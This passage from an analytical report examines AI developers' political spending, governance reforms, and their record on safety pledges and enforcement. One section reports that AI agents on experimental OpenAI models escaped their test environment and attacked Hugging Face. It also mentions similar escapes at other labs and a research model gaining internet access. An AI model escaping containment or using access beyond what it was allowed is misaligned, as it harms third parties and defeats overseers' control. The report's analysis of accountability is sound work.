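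Voters were clearer about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. But people can oppose a data centre without having a view on whether its owner will test a model for dangerous capabilities. A Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites found that 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life.

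Sledge reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties against AI money. Given what McDonnell and Werner found about boycotts, outsiders should check whether the spending shrinks after a backlash or just becomes harder to trace.

### Policies that a board approves

The simplest reform is for a company's directors to take responsibility for its political spending. Under the Center for Political Accountability's 12-point model policy, a senior officer approves every payment in writing, and the board receives regular reports. The board also requires trade associations and nonprofits to explain how they used the company's money. Once a year, the company checks whether the candidates and groups it funds hold positions that conflict with its own values and policies.

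The board has general oversight of political spending at 328 of the 494 S&P 500 companies, and a committee reviews direct contributions at 291. Only about 60 companies have a committee that approves the spending, and Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are not among them.

AI developers that signed the September accord have promised to create an independent board committee to oversee their safety controls. That committee could also review political spending, so the directors who knew most about the company's safety promises would see what it was paying other people to campaign for. They could also ask for a report on executives' largest political gifts, which the model policy doesn't cover.

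Nobody has shown that board oversight makes companies lobby more closely in line with their promises. FirstEnergy adopted the stricter policy after its scandal, so its good score doesn't show whether the policy would have prevented it. Directors may also approve spending that conflicts with the company's promises if they think it will be profitable. But they would then have done so knowingly, and the company would find it harder to blame a careless contractor or an overenthusiastic employee.

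### Publishing gifts to nonprofits

As a second reform, developers could publish every gift to a 501(c)(4), with its amount and terms. The Center singles out the policy of PSEG, a New Jersey energy company, as a good example. Before giving to such a group, PSEG may require it to explain the purpose of the gift, name its decision-makers, and certify that it will not use the money to influence New Jersey elections. PSEG also asks the group to keep the money separate or earmark it for the stated purpose. Two senior executives must approve every gift, and a board committee must hear about any gift above $250,000 within one business day.

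A rule like this would have settled some of the disputes about AI companies' political spending. If Anthropic had published the terms of its first grant to Public First Action in February, journalists would not have mistaken it for election money. If OpenAI published all its payments to nonprofits, outsiders could check whether it helped fund Build American AI, as the group's head claimed. An outside auditor would still need to confirm that OpenAI's list was complete.

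Among the 318 companies that have been in the S&P 500 since 2015, the number that fully disclose or ban gifts to 501(c)(4) nonprofits rose from 65 to 157. It is less clear whether the companies' influence changed, because a company that stops funding these nonprofits can hire more lobbyists instead.

### Comparing lobbying with pledges

A third reform, an annual report on lobbying alignment, is the only one that directly addresses whether a company's lobbying matches its promises, which transparency scores don't measure. In the report, the company lists its promises, describes what it and its trade associations lobbied for, and explains any conflict between the two.

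Investors concerned about climate change have obtained reports from several oil companies on their climate lobbying. Shell reviewed its trade associations in 2019 and left one, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, because its climate positions differed too much from Shell's. In 2020, 53% of the votes at Chevron's annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on whether the company's lobbying was consistent with the Paris climate agreement.

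The effects seem to have been real but limited. The association lost a member and some income when Shell left, but it could go on lobbying. Chevron published a climate lobbying report after the vote, but opposed a California climate bill in 2023. Companies also write these reports themselves, and may understate how far an association's positions differ from their own. Independent assessments, such as InfluenceMap's climate scores, are a useful check.

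A useful report from an AI developer would cover each bill separately. Google, for example, would have to explain the conflict between its promise of independent evaluation in the September accord and the trade group CCIA's campaign against compulsory audits in Illinois. An outsider would learn more about Google's safety promises from that explanation than from its 97.1% disclosure score.

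## Have developers kept their safety commitments, and does their politics predict it?

Outsiders can judge developers' promises by their record as well as their politics, because the oldest joint pledge is now more than three years old and researchers have checked it. The leading developers have kept many of their easier promises, but four of them have weakened or withdrawn the most demanding one, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

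### The White House pledges as a baseline

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays people who find flaws in its AI systems. They applied these to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, giving 480 company-indicator pairs. Two of the researchers independently scored every pair and agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

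The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta and Amazon both scored 66.7%, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent security that didn't disclose it would have scored zero. Other points were too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study couldn't show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour.

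The study can't show whether the recent political spending predicted compliance, because its evidence ends eight months before Leading the Future launched. OpenAI ranked first at the end of the year in which it opposed SB 1047, which is not what you would expect if politics and compliance matched. But it beat Anthropic by only one indicator out of 30, and the two scorers initially disagreed so often that this gap means very little.

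### The 2026 scorecard

The most detailed recent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. OpenAI's and xAI's grades had fallen and Meta's had risen since the previous edition, which the institute announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

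The overall grades are a poor test of whether politics predicts compliance, because they partly measure politics. One indicator covers companies' engagement with AI safety regulation, and the evidence for it includes Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action and Greg Brockman's support for Leading the Future. The institute doesn't publish a separate grade for this indicator, which is part of the information-sharing category. Anthropic got a B+ in that category, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D.

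The grades for safety frameworks are more suitable, but they aren't completely independent of politics either. Every reviewer received all the evidence, including the political evidence, and may have graded a company more generously for supporting a good bill. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads the advocacy group Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI.

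The reviewers' most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. The institute also advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. It did not give Anthropic this advice, but that was before Anthropic's draft bill leaked.

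### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The second was that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable states "currently not possible". The third was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while careless rivals continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Futurism). A board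 member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor, but the old pledge was valuable to outsiders mainly because it seemed to bind Anthropic.

Anthropic's safety policy bound the company less tightly than many people thought. GovAI found that, since the policy's second version, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they also write that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Anthropic similarly left a false impression uncorrected in early 2026, when it let journalists believe that its first grant to Public First Action would be spent on elections.

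Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what the promise was. The company openly withdrew the pledge before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and carrying on. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers still think it broke its commitments. They have a good case, because outsiders needed the pledge for when pausing would be very expensive, and Anthropic removed it as that time approached. GovAI replies that an honest account of what a company will do is better than a commitment it won't follow. That is true, and a modest promise is easier to believe, but it protects people less.

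Anthropic did keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish reports on its models' overall risk every three to six months. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of those reports. Anthropic also stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which adds little because any company has that freedom. Its earlier record on small promises is better evidence. In 2024 it published a list of its own lapses, including finishing a set of tests three days late. A company that reports such minor failures may be more likely to report serious ones.

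The political reason Anthropic gave makes it harder to compare companies. Leading the Future had spent the previous six months campaigning against strict AI rules, and may have contributed to the political climate that Anthropic blamed. If so, money from OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz's founders helped weaken another company's promise. Political spending could then damage safety commitments across the industry without predicting which developer would abandon its own.

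### "Not a safe AI company"

Critics later attacked Anthropic's changed pledge and its politics together. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation" and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition.

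The strange coalition includes the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. It also includes Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). The members disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so they probably object to different parts of Anthropic's lobbying. Tegmark's signature doesn't contradict his institute's scorecard, because a company can rank first with a C+ and still be unsafe.

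The statement contains no new evidence about compliance. "Quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation, and better suits the confidential draft bill. Anthropic had defended its record in September, after a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". It said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The scorecard supports that claim, though the claim depends on rivals' safeguards as well as Anthropic's own.

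Investors were apparently not put off. Anthropic listed its shares the day after the statement appeared and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Nobody knows what it would have raised if it had kept the pledge. But it dropped its best-known safety commitment and still held the largest share listing in history nine months later, so fear of losing investors is a weak reason to expect other companies to keep theirs.

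### OpenAI loses control of its test agents

OpenAI also gave itself more discretion in its written rules. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that its updated Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that its leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. However, OpenAI's most serious failure in 2026 was in its own testing.

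In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

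OpenAI didn't choose to attack anyone, so the incident is weaker evidence of bad faith than deliberately releasing a dangerous model would be. But good monitoring costs money and slows research. If the complaint is right that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, it failed to keep a promise when doing so was expensive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta.

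OpenAI responded by pausing some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A research model then gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Under the new rules described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review the evidence of a model's safety before the company uses the model internally, and again before releasing it.

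These pauses are some of the best evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay for safety, but they were short, and the first followed a public embarrassment. OpenAI has yet to show that it would hold back a finished product for months over a danger that only its own staff knew about.

### Google, Meta and xAI

There is less public evidence about the other three companies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. They couldn't tell which body inside the company, if any, could stop a release over its executives' objections.

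Meta weakened its pause commitment too, but the second version of its framework covers more kinds of risk, and Meta now does more testing. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that bars a former employee from criticising the company. This makes Meta's other promises harder to check, because often only insiders know that a company has broken one.

xAI has the weakest record of the five. It has set danger thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure that links crossing one to a decision about release. A company with such a framework could hardly break it. xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors.

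### Compliance and politics side by side

The table combines Wang and colleagues' scores with the institute's grades for safety frameworks and each company's main political conduct.

| Company | White House pledges, end of 2024 | Safety framework, July 2026 | Main retreat or failure | Political conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | B- | Withdrew its pledge to pause | Funded advocacy for stricter rules, then circulated a weaker draft bill |
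| OpenAI | 83.3% | C+ | Lost control of agents that attacked Hugging Face | Opposed SB 1047 and later backed audits; its president funded Leading the Future |
| Google | 76.7% | C | Dropped earlier pause commitments | Opposed SB 1047; its trade association opposed audits |
| Meta | 66.7% | C- | Weakened its pause commitment and enforced a non-disparagement agreement | Opposed SB 1047 and set aside $65 million for state super PACs |
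| xAI | Not included | D | Has no procedure linking thresholds to releases | Took few positions; Elon Musk backed SB 1047 |

At first sight, developers' politics and compliance seem related. Anthropic has done the most to support binding rules and has the best framework grade, while Meta has funded some of the opposition to them and has one of the worst grades.

The pattern depends heavily on where xAI is ranked. If an outsider ranks the five companies by their support for binding safety rules and puts Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, the order matches the framework grades exactly. A random ranking would have a 1 in 120 chance of doing so. But xAI is hard to place. If the outsider puts it second because Musk supported SB 1047, 31 of the 120 possible orders would match the grades at least as well, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation, a measure of how closely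 two rankings agree. That is about one in four, so chance could easily produce a match this close. OpenAI is nearly as hard to place, since it has both opposed and supported safety bills.

Even a perfect match between companies' politics and their safety records would have several possible explanations. Anthropic's founders may care more about safety, which would lead them both to write a better framework and to support regulation. A company that writes detailed policies will also score well on measures that reward publication, whether or not it follows them. Meta and Google had large businesses before they built frontier models, and they may oppose AI bills for reasons that have nothing to do with their frameworks. With only five companies, researchers can't separate the effect of politics from these other differences.

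Following each company over time doesn't help much either, because the political and safety records often point in different directions:

- Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift on 12 February 2026 and withdrew its pledge to pause twelve days later.
- OpenAI endorsed compulsory audits in May, and its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.
- Meta's overall grade improved from a D to a D+ while it was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.
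- Musk supported a strict safety bill in 2024, and xAI received the lowest framework grade of the five in 2026.

Safety failures can also influence a developer's politics. OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August, a month after the attack. Its poor safety record for the year may well have caused its support for regulation, but comparing that record with only its latest political position would not show this.

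The evidence is too limited to show whether political conduct predicts compliance. It does rule out simply trusting every company that funded or endorsed safety laws, since an outsider who did so would have been surprised several times in 2026.

### When a framework is more than a promise

State laws such as California's SB 53 give developers a reason to follow their safety frameworks whatever their politics, because violations can now bring fines as well as bad publicity.

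These laws don't necessarily cover everything a company has promised. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge to pause, is voluntary. A developer can therefore put its ambitious promises in one document and its legal obligations in another. The second document is the better guide to what a state can enforce, but even for the commitments in it, the laws do little to stop a company from openly lowering its standards.

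Consumer protection law applies more widely. It generally forbids businesses to deceive the public about their products and conduct, so a false safety claim can be illegal even if no AI law required the safety measure. California relied on this kind of law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing its unfair competition law along with a law on public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms the community at large. In the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the case concerns deceptive safety claims. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

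The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, is also investigating. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about incidents and safeguards. The subpoenas don't mean that either company broke the law, but both companies now know that officials may compare their safety claims with their internal records.

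This kind of enforcement works better for claims about the present, such as "we monitor every test", than for promises about the future, because a company can say it sincerely meant them at the time. It may also lead companies to make fewer specific promises, because vague ones give prosecutors almost nothing to check.

Politics could also affect enforcement, since the president appoints the FTC's commissioners and a company with allies in the White House might hope for lenient treatment. There is no sign of that so far. The agency sent subpoenas to both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though the Brockmans had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC. But outsiders should trust legal enforcement less if companies can influence the people in charge of it.

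### Outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company might notice a broken promise sooner than courts, which usually act after something has gone wrong. In July the Future of Life Institute found that almost no developer had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Some companies paid the outside testers, and OpenAI said external testing had finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

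Outside evaluators' access improved that autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

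How much this reduces the importance of politics depends on how well the evaluators can tell a company that keeps its promises from one that doesn't. In the earlier example, Brockman's gift lowered the estimate for OpenAI from 50% to 38%. Suppose an evaluator then gives the company a clean report. The figures for the evaluators are also invented.

| Quality of the evaluator | Promise-keepers that get a clean report | Promise-breakers that get one | Estimate if there had been no gift | Estimate after the gift |
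|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 40% | 67% | 55% |
| Strong | 95% | 5% | 95% | 92% |

The gift still makes a difference of 12 percentage points after a report from a weak evaluator, the same as before the report, but only three points after one from a strong evaluator. An outsider with good inspection reports could therefore mostly ignore who paid for which campaign.

The present arrangements are probably somewhere between the two. The evaluators have good access, but they are new to the work, and each of OpenAI's assessors covers only an agreed part of the company's activities. They can also report only on what a company has done so far, so a clean report in December 2026 is weak evidence of whether the company would withhold a far more profitable model in 2028.

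Both companies also invited their evaluators voluntarily and could presumably let the agreements lapse. A developer's political conduct remains useful evidence of whether it would. A developer that supports laws making such access compulsory is giving up some of its freedom to send evaluators away when their findings become inconvenient. Outsiders have reason to wonder how long the access will last if a developer welcomes evaluators while lobbying to keep their access voluntary.
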